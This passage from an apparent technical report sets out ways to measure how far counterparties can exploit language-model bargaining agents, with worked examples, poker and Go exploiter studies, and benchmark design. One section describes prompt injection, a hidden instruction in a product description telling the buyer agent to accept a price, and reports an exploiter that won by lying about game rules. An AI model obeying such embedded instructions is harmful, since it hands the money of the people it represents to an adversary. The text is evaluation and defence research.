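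Nobody can try every seller in C, so the result is only a lower bound, and the tester has to declare the size of the search as well. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for zero-sum games with hidden information, is a good example. It reports the best of ten searches, each 3,000 training steps long, and treats a search as probably too short if the exploiter earns less than the policy under test earns against a copy of itself. In the bargain over 40, earning less than 18 would similarly suggest that the search was too short, because the exploiter could have done better by copying an ordinary seller.

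The first half of the formula is standard. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for instance, estimates the exploitability of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, as the average reward of an opponent trained against it. This fell from about 1 unit a round early in Solly's training to about 0.25 later. The paper subtracts no benchmark. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, fits an opponent to a language model's choices in a simple game, tests it on choices not used in the fitting, and expresses its gain as a share of a benchmark, which is what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. This works because the game has only one equilibrium. Bargaining has far too many, so G₀ has to be defined another way.

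### (c) The agent's loss

The exploiter gained 12.6, but the buyer lost 16.6. A developer acting for the buyer will care more about the second figure:

loss(π_B) = u_B(π_B, ordinary sellers) − u_B(π_B, π_S*),

where π_S* is the exploiter that earned the most in (b). The difference of 4 went to nobody. It is the surplus of 40 that both sides gave up in the one bargain out of ten that failed. In general, when the gain and the loss are both measured from the same ordinary sellers,

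loss − gain = 40 × (fall in the share of deals closed).

If the exploiter closes *more* deals than ordinary sellers do, the difference is negative. Suppose ordinary sellers closed only 80% of deals at 78, earning 14.4 on average and leaving the buyer 17.6. A seller who closed every deal at 80 would earn 20 and leave the buyer 20. The seller gains 5.6, and the buyer is 2.4 better off. A search for the most profitable seller may well find one like this, which nobody would call an exploiter, so the seller's gain should always be reported together with the buyer's loss.

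The two can also differ in games where no deal can fail. In one version of Foster's game, a player called Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns $80 for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. Column earns $20 when Row earns $10, and $10 otherwise. In equilibrium, Row picks Top half the time and earns $18.75 on average, while Column earns $15. The six language models that Foster tested with reasoning switched on picked Top at least 95% of the time when the largest payoff was $80. If Row picks Top 95% of the time and Column always chooses Right, Column earns an average of $19.50, which is $4.50 more than in equilibrium, and Row earns $10.50, which is $8.25 less.

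An experiment with free text produced a wider gap. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), models exchanged messages and then divided coins that were often worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Models trained to maximise the players' joint earnings made 49.9 each when they played one another. Against "defectors", trained only for their own reward, they made 17.5 and the defectors made 50.6. Relative to 49.9, the defectors gained 0.7 and the cooperators lost 32.4. The defectors had trained against one another, so an exploiter trained against these cooperators might gain more. This weakness may be common. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) warns that agents trained where both sides can profit may have learned to cooperate in ways that an adversary can exploit.

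The definition must specify a seller who seeks profit, because the seller who harms the buyer most is one who refuses to trade. Even equally profitable sellers can harm the buyer by different amounts. A seller who closed every deal at 90.60 would also earn 30.60, but would leave the buyer 9.40 instead of 5.40. A simple rule, introduced here and not taken from the literature, is to report the buyer's larger loss when exploiters tie.

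### (d) Regret against named opponents

The fourth definition keeps the seller fixed and asks how much better a different buyer could have done:

regret(π_B, π_S) = max over π_B′ of u_B(π_B′, π_S) − u_B(π_B, π_S).

Suppose the exploiter would never have accepted less than 94. The best possible buyer would then have accepted 94 every time and kept 6. The buyer in the table kept 5.4, so its regret is 0.6. Suppose also that the ordinary sellers would have come down to 70 if pressed. The best possible buyer would have kept 30 against them, while the buyer in the table kept 22, so its regret is 8. Its regret is therefore about thirteen times as high against the sellers who charged it 78 as against the one who charged it 94.

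Regret is a fair measure of how well an agent bargains with the people it is likely to meet, but a poor measure of how badly it can be exploited. Anyone who chooses the opponents can make regret small. For example, if every seller posts one price and never moves, any buyer that accepts has no regret, even one that would have paid 100 if asked.

The tester must know the opponent's full policy to compute regret exactly. Zhang and colleagues used counterparties that follow known formulas, which let the researchers compute a nearly optimal policy by working backwards from the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% of what that policy earns and GPT-4o-mini earned 22.2%, so their regret was about 24% and 78% of the policy's earnings. The policy isn't exactly optimal because it treats prices and beliefs in discrete steps, and in some conditions a model that had been told the counterparty's hidden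 traits earned more.

When the opponent is another language model, a tester can compare the agent only with the alternatives available, which can make regret look much too low. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) warn about this in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. In one of their example games, there are three strategies, and if both players use the first, either could gain 0.1 by switching to the second or 3 by switching to the third. A tester who had considered only the first two would report a regret of 0.1 instead of 3.

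### Two quantities with one name

Researchers use "exploitability" for both regret and the counterparty's gain, sometimes in the same paragraph. Regret is how much the agent could gain by improving its strategy against a fixed opponent, while the counterparty's gain is how much the opponent could gain by improving its strategy against a fixed agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes exploitability as the "performance deficit against an exact worst-case adversary", but its formula averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), on attacks against teams of learning agents, separates the two, stating that the limit on what an attacker can achieve may be defined either as the victim's regret or as the attacker's best response to the victim.

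The habit comes from two-player zero-sum games, where it matters little because the two totals are equal. In bargaining, NashConv adds the counterparty's gain to the agent's regret. For the buyer in the table and its ordinary sellers, the sum is 12.6 + 8 = 20.6. A developer who saw only this sum could not tell whether to make the buyer harder to fool or better at haggling. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) raises a similar objection for games with more than two players, where NashConv can stay the same while one player's possible gain doubles.

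### What to subtract from the exploiter's earnings

The counterparty's gain depends on the benchmark. Suppose a third kind of seller, the best exploiter that may send only prices, closes every deal at 84 and earns 24. The same exploiter then has three different scores.

| Benchmark | Benchmark earnings | Exploiter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus | 20 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary sellers | 18 | 12.6 |
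| Best exploiter that sends only prices | 24 | 6.6 |

Using these as benchmarks for a bargaining agent, and the price-only exploiter in particular, is a proposal made here and not an established convention.

An equal split is the easiest baseline to compute, since the tester sets both limits and needs no other sellers. But it treats any advantage of the seller's position as a weakness of the buyer. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller always named the first price, and sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus. If the surplus were 40, the seller would get 27.1, which is 7.1 more than an equal share, and this baseline would count that 7.1 as a gain against o3 before anyone had tried to exploit it.

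Ordinary sellers avoid this problem because they have the same role as the exploiter, but their earnings as a benchmark also depend on the buyer. If a buyer pays 94 to everyone who asks, ordinary sellers earn 34, an exploiter who also gets 94 gains nothing over them, and the buyer's loss by definition (c) is also 0. If the benchmark is published next to the gain, readers can see this because ordinary sellers are taking 34 out of 40.

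"Ordinary" can also mean several things. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, defectors earned only 27.5 each when they played one another. If that payoff is the baseline, their gain against the cooperators is 23.1 instead of 0.7.

### The price-only comparison

The third benchmark isolates what language adds. In the example, an exploiter can raise its earnings from 18 to 24 just by being stubborn about the price, and by another 6.6 through what it says. If that second gain were close to zero, the developer could stop worrying about sob stories and invented rival bidders and work on how the buyer responds to offers.

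Both exploiters need the same search budget for the comparison to be fair. An exploiter that can write messages can also choose not to, so its best possible earnings are at least as high as the price-only exploiter's. If the test shows the reverse, the search over messages was too small. The tester should also remove only the seller's messages. If the buyer stops writing too, the difference in earnings will include whatever the seller could gain from information in the buyer's messages. That is leakage, which is a separate question.

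*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives some idea of how language affects bargaining outcomes, though it did not use exploiters. It reran a bargaining experiment with messages switched off on both sides, so the agents exchanged only offers and decisions to accept or reject. Slightly fewer pairs reached a deal. The buyers' average share hardly changed, but removing messages shifted deals in buyers' favor for OpenAI's baseline and mid-tier models and in sellers' favor for Google's mid-tier and flagship models. An average over models could therefore hide a large effect of language on the one model a developer plans to use.

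Zhang and colleagues kept the messages but varied how much they revealed. Some counterparties write in a tone that reflects their real stance, while others with similar pricing rules give little away. All 13 agents captured less of the surplus when the messages were informative, although the extra information should have helped them. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine agents. The researchers think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. The largest drop is worth about 2.5 on a surplus of 40, and it occurred with counterparties that didn't choose their words to exploit anyone.

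### Agents that score well by refusing to trade

A buyer that rejects every offer has a shortfall of 0. No seller can earn anything from it, so its score on (b) is 0 if the benchmark is ordinary sellers and −20 if the benchmark is an equal split. Its loss under definition (c) is also 0. Only regret shows that its strategy is poor, and only if the named opponents were willing to trade.

A less extreme buyer can also benefit. Suppose the stubborn buyer never pays more than 61, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. No seller can make a profit of more than 1 from this buyer, but it buys only from sellers with a cost of 60. The four possible surpluses are 40, 30, 20 and 10, so it realises 40% of the expected surplus.

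Each of these measures therefore needs to appear beside the share of surplus realised:

share realised = (total surplus in the deals that closed) ÷ (total surplus in all bargains where a deal was possible).

Results should also include the agent's own share of the available surplus. Against ordinary sellers, the buyer in the opening table realises 100% of that surplus and keeps 55%. Against the exploiter, it realises 90% and keeps 13.5%. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by a similar figure, the average share of the surplus a model wins when it makes a deal, multiplied by how often it makes one. As a buyer, o3 scores 47.2% × 98.0%, or 46.3%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 24.3% × 86.4%, or 21.0%. Of the five buyers, o3 conceded the most slowly and also closed the most deals, so reporting realised surplus doesn't have to penalise tough bargaining.

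Training can unintentionally push an agent towards refusal. Liu and colleagues rewarded a buyer for its share of the surplus, and early in training it learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of updates, the offers were so low that many bargains ended in deadlock. The buyer recovered because a failed bargain brought it no reward. If it had been trained only to keep the counterparty's gain down, deadlock would have been a perfect result and the buyer would have had no reason to recover.

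### Which messages count as bargaining moves

A language model reads the other side's messages as text, the same way it reads its own instructions. A seller can take advantage of this by writing, within a long product description, that the buyer's instructions have changed and the buyer must accept the next price. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The declaration of class C must specify whether sellers may use it, because allowing it can determine the measured exploitability.

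Suppose such a message works every time on the buyer in the table, and the software accepts prices up to 200. The seller then charges 200 and earns 140, a gain of 122 over ordinary sellers. With a price check, it can charge only 100, for a gain of 22. If the class excludes hidden instructions, the gain is 12.6 with or without the check. A search for the most profitable seller will favour a trick like this whenever it finds one, and the score will then measure the software's security instead of the agent's bargaining. A score that excludes such messages leaves out losses that real counterparties could cause, since they won't observe the restriction. It makes sense to run the search with and without these messages and publish both results.

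The boundary isn't always obvious. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to exploit a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B in their coin game, where a round of rock-paper-scissors decides which player values the coins more. The exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Most people would probably call this dishonest bargaining, since it is a lie about the rules that the victim could have checked, not a hidden instruction. A message saying "our system can only process offers above 95" is harder to classify, because it might be an ordinary bluff or an attempt to pass for an instruction.

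Researchers already make choices of this sort, though they seldom present them as part of a definition. Liu and colleagues intercept every reply in which the seller would go below its cost, so that their buyer cannot profit from what they call "hallucinated" concessions. This makes sense for training a buyer to persuade, but if the seller were the agent under test, the same rule would hide the deals that definition (a) counts.

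The definition of the class should also specify what the exploiter knows. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* lets the attacker practise against the victim without limit but doesn't let it see the victim's weights. A seller that could read the buyer's weights might earn more, and one that met the buyer only once would probably earn less.

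## Searching for the counterparty that gains most

To measure the counterparty's gain, the tester has to find the most profitable seller in a declared class. This is much easier than solving the whole bargaining game because the buyer agent's policy is fixed. The buyer may respond at random, but it never adapts its policy to the seller's, so the tester only has to optimize the seller's policy. The tester can therefore use ordinary search or reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, and doesn't have to choose among equilibria.

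The buyer agent must stay fixed throughout the test. If its supplier updates the underlying model, or if the agent remembers earlier conversations, the buyer changes as the seller practises.

The true average earnings of any seller the search finds are only a lower bound on what a best response would earn. If the search finds no seller who earns more than the ordinary 18 in the bargain over 40, the buyer may be hard to exploit or the search may have been poor. The best evidence on how poor a search can be comes from poker, where researchers can sometimes compute exactly what a best response earns and compare it with the search's result.

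### Looking one move ahead

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a search that takes little computation. Like the exact calculation, it tracks how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand.

To choose a move, an exact best responder would consider everything that could follow. The local version assumes that either the opponent folds immediately or the hand finishes with no more betting. It therefore needs only the size of the pot, the chance that the opponent folds and the chance of winning if the opponent doesn't.

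Suppose the pot is 10, there is no bet to match, and the exploiter would win 40% of the time if both players simply turned over their cards at the end. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the exploiter bets 10, the opponent folds 60% of the time, mostly with weak hands, and the exploiter wins only 25% of the hands that continue. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5,

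so the exploiter bets. It plays a large number of hands this way, and its average winnings are the estimate. Since every one of its moves is legal, a perfect opponent would win at least as much on average.

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition had beaten one another by less than 24 milliblinds a hand. Local best response won an estimated 4,020 milliblinds a hand from Slumbot, which came second, and 3,302 from Act1, which came third. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Act1 lost less to local best response than Slumbot did, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition.

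The search can also fall far short of the largest possible gain. Against a 2013 version of Hyperborean, an exploiter that could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round won 619 milliblinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds and bet only in the last two, it won 5,062. A perfect exploiter can't do better with fewer options, so the difference came entirely from the search's shortcut, which is to choose each action as if no more betting will follow. This makes the exploiter put its money in too early, before it has much information about the opponent's cards.

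Another poker program used exact information about the cards but considered only four kinds of action. Local best response, limited to the same four, lost 536 milliblinds a hand to it, so a tester who ran only that version would have had no evidence of any weakness. A full best response with those four actions would have won 90 milliblinds a hand, and local best response won 2,403 when it was allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

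A similar search is possible in bargaining, though this version is a sketch, not an established method. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 is considering asking for 90 and assumes it will earn 10 on average if the buyer refuses. The tester runs copies of the buyer under each limit the buyer might have. The copies accept a plain request for 90 in 20% of runs, and in 50% of runs when the seller invents a rival bidder. The plain request is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 and the lie is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, so the seller lies. This search would also be greedy, because a lie in round two may make the buyer harder to persuade in the next eight rounds, and the assumed 10 is not adjusted for that.

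### Learning to exploit

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. In approximate best response, Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a deeper search and a neural network trained on the exploiter's own games. The exploiter uses the network to pick out promising moves and to estimate how much it will eventually win from a position.

1. At each decision, draw the opponent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities that its policy implies.
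2. Play forward in simulation, favouring moves that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations.
3. Stop at the end of the game or at a position new to the search, where the network's estimate stands in for the result. Record the result for every decision along the way. The records group together positions that the exploiter can't tell apart, so it can't profit from seeing hidden cards.
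4. Repeat this 800 times (the number used in the card and dice games) and choose a move according to how often the simulations tried it.
5. After the game, train the network to predict both the final result and how often the search tried each move. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

The table shows how much of the exact answer each method found. Leduc poker is a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The "trained agent" in each game used a standard form of reinforcement learning. A dash means the researchers did not report a result.

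| Game and fixed opponent | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random moves | 86% | – |
| Leduc poker, trained agent | 93% | – |
| Liar's Dice, random moves | 94% | – |
| Liar's Dice, trained agent | 97% | – |
| Hold'em, always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Hold'em, always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Hold'em, random moves | 99% | 65% |

(The paper's text describes the hold'em game as no-limit, but a caption says limit. The exact figure for always calling, 2.33 big blinds over the two seats, fits limit better, since Lisý and Bowling put the loss from always calling in no-limit at about 50 big blinds a hand.)

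The last two rows matter most to a tester. Local best response assumes that the opponent will call until the end. The always-calling player does this, so local best response easily beats the more sophisticated method against it. Exploiting the random player takes several moves of planning, and there the more sophisticated method does better. Either method alone would have missed about a third of the exploitability of one of these very simple opponents, so testers benefit from running searches that work in different ways.

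Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against chess and Go programs they had built with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the program, saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of the versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. The researchers think the exploiter never won a game against those later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program was not especially strong, since with search it could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at level 5 but no higher. The exploiter's failure is therefore weak evidence that the program was hard to exploit.

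Bargaining usually gives an exploiter more to learn from, because a seller who gets a price of 79 instead of 78 has already found a small improvement. But some weaknesses provide no gradual reward. If a buyer obeys one odd phrase in a product description and ignores similar phrases, a seller can practise for a very long time without finding it.

In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the AlphaZero program no matter how many simulations the program ran before each move, though learning took significantly longer with more simulations. The exploit depended on how the software scored the game. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The program predicted its own victory until the end, and it would have won under human scoring, because human players remove dead stones, those with no hope of avoiding capture. Most computer Go software leaves them on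 the board, so the exploiter won.

An exploiter of a bargaining agent could also win by taking advantage of something the payoffs leave out. In the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built, payoffs depend only on the price, so a seller trained there might learn to charge 99 and promise free delivery and a ten-year warranty that cost it nothing. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whether the real seller would have to keep those promises. The tester should read the winning exploiter's conversations before reporting its gain.

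Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, credit Timbers and a 2023 paper by Wang and others with finding weaknesses in Go programs that play at human level. A developer who retrains a program to resist such an attack has to repeat the whole search, because defeating the old exploiter shows only that the old exploit no longer works. Martin and Sandholm point out that a small change in one player's strategy can abruptly change the best response to it, so the new exploit may be very different from the old one.

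Repeated searches take a lot of computation. Each large-game experiment ran for a day, using 64 specialised processors to play and four to learn. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and the learned one takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. A learned exploiter therefore makes sense only where the exact calculation is infeasible.

### Strong opponents are not exploiters

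Testing an agent against the best available negotiator takes less work than searching for the counterparty that gains most, but it can miss most of the agent's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues ran the equivalent test in poker, matching their trained Leduc agent against a near-equilibrium program with an exploitability of about 0.00001. The program won 0.72 a game. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, so a perfect exploiter would have won half of that, 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats. The match therefore revealed only 30% of the agent's weakness. A player who moves at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so training had left the agent slightly more exploitable than random play.

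No fixed correction would repair such a figure. In Liar's Dice, the near-equilibrium program won 87% of what was available.

A similar problem arises when a tester uses an exploiter trained against a different opponent. Li and colleagues trained over 100 search-based agents for a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal and selected the two that were most competitive against other programs. Then 129 people played 547 games for real money against these two and three other programs. The two competitive agents earned about 5.5 points a game from people, while a simpler program trained by self-play without search earned 6.5. An agent chosen for its fairness earned 6.0, which is within the margin of error of the competitive pair's score. Success against programs did not carry over to people. For the same reason, results from a seller trained against a cheap substitute for the buyer's agent may not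 show how exploitable the agent that the developer plans to use is.

### Bargaining without words

Li and colleagues removed the language from Deal or No Deal, a game that has been popular for research on negotiation in language. Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. The players take turns proposing a division, for up to ten turns in all, and both get nothing if they never agree.

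Approximate best response can't handle a game like this when there are too many possible hidden values to track exactly. Li and colleagues train a network to predict the other player's values from the proposals so far. Their search samples values from these predictions instead of the exact probabilities used by the older method. The network learns from the exploiter's practice games, for which the tester knows the true values and can provide them afterwards.

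They ran this search against three fixed agents: one that moved at random, one that had learned to beat the random one, and one that had learned by playing itself. Against the third, a learner without search never reached the level of the searching exploiters, even after 20,000 games. The learned guesses eventually worked about as well as the exact probabilities, which is encouraging for bargaining, where exact probabilities are rarely available. But these exploiters could choose only how to divide the items, so their gains correspond to the price-only benchmark and leave out whatever a seller could add by talking.

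*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods in which the search for a best response is one part of a larger procedure. These methods start with a few policies, find an equilibrium among them, train a best response to that equilibrium, add it to the collection and repeat. The training step is the kind of search a tester needs, because the learner faces a fixed opponent in each round. But that opponent is a mixture of the method's own policies, and it changes from round to round. To measure a given bargaining agent, a tester would run one round with that agent as the only opponent.

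When no player can find a better response with limited computing, Bighashdel and colleagues also sensibly describe the result in their survey as a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, which they take to mean "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the best response as a computer program. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules and either the opponents' source code or a description of how they play, and writes a Python function that chooses moves. In one version, it gets the function's score and tries again, up to ten times. In another, an evolutionary search produces many variations and keeps improving the best ones.

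A developer could read an exploit written as a program instead of having to infer it from thousands of conversations. If the program refuses everything until round nine and then asks for 99, the developer has a good idea of how to fix the buyer. But Hennes and colleagues tested the idea on repeated rock-paper-scissors and repeated Leduc poker, with no bargaining or text, and their programs responded to mixtures of earlier programs rather than to an outside agent. A language model has no short source code to paste into a prompt, so the exploiter would have to work from sample conversations. A tester would also have to change the version with ten attempts, which stops as soon as the new program is no longer losing, because measuring exploitability requires looking for larger gains.

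### Exploiters that can write

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, make conversation searchable by giving each player a short list of instructions. In a fruit-trading game, a player chooses at each turn whether its next message should be calm, assertive, submissive or in any tone, and a language model writes the message. In a meeting-scheduling game, the player chooses which day to propose, and in a debate, whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion. Another language model reads the finished conversation and works out the payoffs. With so few choices, a standard poker algorithm can approximate an equilibrium.

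The resulting NashConv, averaged over 200 games of each kind, was 0.009 for trading fruit, 0.010 for scheduling meetings and 0.024 for debates. These values are small, but they include only what a player could gain by choosing other instructions from the list. In a separate experiment on fruit trading, the researchers let the method sample new tones, and it added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". A NashConv computed over the original four tones leaves out what a trader could gain by sounding angry or by inventing a rival bidder.

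Gemp and colleagues held one agent fixed in one comparison. They started with two unguided language models and calculated how much one player would gain by switching to the equilibrium instructions. The gain was 0.038 in fruit trading and 0.106 in debates. The player who switched was playing an equilibrium, not a best response to the unguided model, so, as in the Leduc match, an exploiter might have gained much more.

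If a language model computes the payoffs, an exploiter might also learn to write messages that mislead it, which would repeat the Go problem. The researchers found their scoring model's errors acceptably small on simple template conversations, but an exploiter would not stick to templates. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this risk by separating binding offers from talk.

With reinforcement learning, the exploiter learns to choose its own words instead of relying on a list of instructions. Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to bargain in their simulator. The models first imitated bargains that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself, then practised against a fixed GPT-4.1.

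For each item and pair of limits, the trainee completes eight bargains, and the training method compares them. Suppose the trainee is a seller that earns 18 in seven bargains and 34 in the eighth. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 5.3, so the eighth bargain scores (34 − 20)/5.3, or about 2.6, and the others score about −0.4. Training makes everything the seller wrote in the eighth bargain more likely and everything it wrote in the others slightly less likely. If all eight had earned 18, every score would be zero and the seller would learn nothing about how to earn more, as apparently happened to the chess exploiter.

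Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the gain in surplus. That loss would be odd for an exploiter, but the aim was to train a good general bargainer. Unlike in an exploitability test, the model was trained as both buyer and seller, penalised for drifting too far from the imitation model, and rewarded for following the simulator's protocol as well as for the outcome. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances.

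A tester could reuse most of this setup by fixing the exploiter's role and rewarding it only for its own payoff. The trained exploiter should gain at least as much as untrained counterparties such as o3, which sometimes got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss.

Piche and colleagues came closer to a real exploitability test in their coin game, where the trained exploiter came up with the lie about rock-paper-scissors, which a list of tones would not have contained. Training doesn't guarantee finding the best lie, since an exploiter that discovers a decent one early may spend the rest of its training refining it.

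Martin and Sandholm address a version of this problem in games with continuous choices. They keep several candidate responses and train all of them, giving more weight to those that rank higher. If only the leading candidate learned, the others would have no chance to catch up. A tester could do the same with sellers, so that one who bluffs stays in the search even if one who stalls does better at first.

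### The luckiest of a hundred sellers

Each of these searches keeps the best-scoring of many candidates, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the tester scores each of 100 candidate sellers on 25 bargains, and a seller's share of the surplus varies from bargain to bargain with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each seller's average score then has a standard error of 0.3/√25 = 0.06.

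Suppose all 100 sellers are equally good. Their scores still differ by luck, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore too high by about 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.15.

On a surplus of 40, that is 6. If every candidate really earns the ordinary 18, the winner will appear to earn about 24, and the tester will report a gain of 6 from a buyer that none of them can exploit. The winner's search score is therefore no longer a safe lower bound. In the earlier example, a seller's messages added 6.6 to what it could gain through prices alone, so luck could produce an effect of nearly that size.

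The error grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Candidates, 25 bargains each | Inflation of the best score | On a surplus of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |

The inflation in the winner's score shrinks when some candidates really are better than others, because part of the winner's lead then comes from skill. If the sellers' true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.06, the inflation with 100 candidates falls to about 0.11.

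Testing the winner alone on bargains that played no part in choosing it removes the inflation. With 400 new bargains, the standard error is 0.015, or 0.6 on a surplus of 40. Scoring every candidate on 100 bargains would only halve the inflation, and would take 10,000 bargains instead of 2,500. The winner's new bargains should use newly drawn limits as well as new conversations, since a seller may have won by suiting the particular limits in the search. The tester also has to accept the new score. If the winner does worse than expected, testing the runner-up and reporting the higher of the two scores would bring the selection error back.

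Developers face the same error when they compare versions of an agent and choose the one that seems hardest to exploit, because a version can look safe when its exploiter happened to train badly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, choose among sets of policies by estimated exploitability and adjust the estimates to make the choice less sensitive to such errors. For a bargaining agent, the simplest protection is to run a new search against the chosen version before release.

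### How hard to search, and how to check

Testing an exploiter on fresh bargains measures how much it gains, but not how much a better exploiter would gain. Plotting the gain against the size of the search gives some idea of that. Suppose the best seller found after 100 practice bargains gains 3, and the best found after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 gain 8, 12 and 12.6, with each gain measured on fresh bargains. The curve has nearly flattened, so ten times more search of the same kind would probably add little. If the last figure had been 20, the search would have stopped too soon.

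A flat curve can still mislead. The curve for the later chess programs would have been flat at zero, but it would have looked the same whether the programs were sound or the exploiter had learned nothing.

The curve also helps separate hard-to-find weaknesses from obvious ones, which exploitability alone can't do. Timbers and colleagues suggest judging an agent partly by how much training its exploiter needs. A buyer that loses 12 to a seller with ten practice bargains is in more immediate danger than one that loses 12 only after 100,000. For this purpose, the horizontal axis should count bargains with the agent rather than hours of computing, because a developer can limit how often a customer practises but not the customer's computing power.

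The tester can also check the search by running it on an agent whose best response is already known. The buyer who haggles for nine rounds and then accepts any price below 100 is a good candidate. With prices in whole numbers, a perfect seller earns 39 from this buyer, so a search that finds a seller who earns 36 has reached 92% of the maximum. The rule-based counterparties of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues would also work.

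Dividing the gain found against a real agent by 0.92 would be a mistake, because the share that a search recovers depends on the opponent. In the same hold'em game, approximate best response recovered 99% of the answer against one simple player and 69% against another. A better way to calibrate is to plant several kinds of weakness and see which ones the search misses. One practice buyer might give in at the deadline, another might raise its offer whenever a seller mentions a rival bidder, and a third might obey a single unusual phrase. If the search catches the first two and misses the third, finding no such phrase in the real agent is little evidence that none exists.

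## Tests against fixed panels of counterparties

In a fixed-panel test, the tester writes or chooses a set of counterparties in advance, runs the agent against each of them, and reports the agent's average and lowest earnings across the panel. This takes less work than searching for an exploiter. That search has to start again with every new version of an agent, and failing to find an exploiter proves little. Every agent meets the same panel, so scores are comparable and anyone can repeat the test. The drawback is that the counterparties never learn from the agent's mistakes.

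### A panel that follows published rules

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents against a panel of this kind, a simulator called TERMS-Bench. Each counterparty has a hidden type, made up of its reservation price, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent plays the buyer in half the bargains and the seller in the rest, and the two sides exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds. A formula with some randomness determines all the counterparty's decisions. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts each decision into words but can't change the price.

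Take the bargain over 40, where the seller's cost is 60, and suppose the seller is asking 100. In each round it gives up a fraction λ of the distance between its last price and its cost:

λ = 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency − r × (buyer's recent concessions) + stance adjustment.

The buyer's recent concessions are its average move over the last few rounds, as a share of the permitted price range. The number r sets how strongly the seller takes advantage of them. The stance adjustment is +0.10 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. If λ is negative, the seller does not change its price.

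A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5, facing a buyer who hasn't moved, has a λ of 0.26 and drops from 100 to 89.60. Suppose the buyer has instead been raising its offers by 10% of the price range each round. In the mildest family of counterparties, r is 0.5 for a neutral seller, so λ falls to 0.21 and the new price is 91.60. In the harshest, r is 2.6 for an aggressive seller, which makes λ negative, and the price stays at 100. (These figures leave out the random noise.)

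The counterparty accepts an offer within its limit with a probability that rises with the offer, the counterparty's urgency and the number of rounds played. If prices can range from 0 to 200, the neutral seller has a 59% chance of accepting a steady offer of 80 in round four and a 75% chance in round ten. From the fifth round, it may also walk away, but only from offers outside its limit.

The six families use the same formulas with different settings.

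| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | mild | tone reflects stance |
| Taciturn | mild | always neutral |
| Expressive | strong | tone reflects stance |
| Strategic | strong | always neutral |
| Stochastic | moderate, with noisy prices | tone loosely reflects stance |
| Adversarial | strongest, and 80% are aggressive | always tense and pressing |

Each family appears in three situations: an ordinary bargain where a deal is possible, one where the counterparty is in an unusual hurry, and one where no price suits both sides. Every agent faces 100 bargains for each combination of family and situation, or 1,800 in total, and the hidden types are the same for all agents. Agents aren't told which family they are facing.

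### What the agents earned

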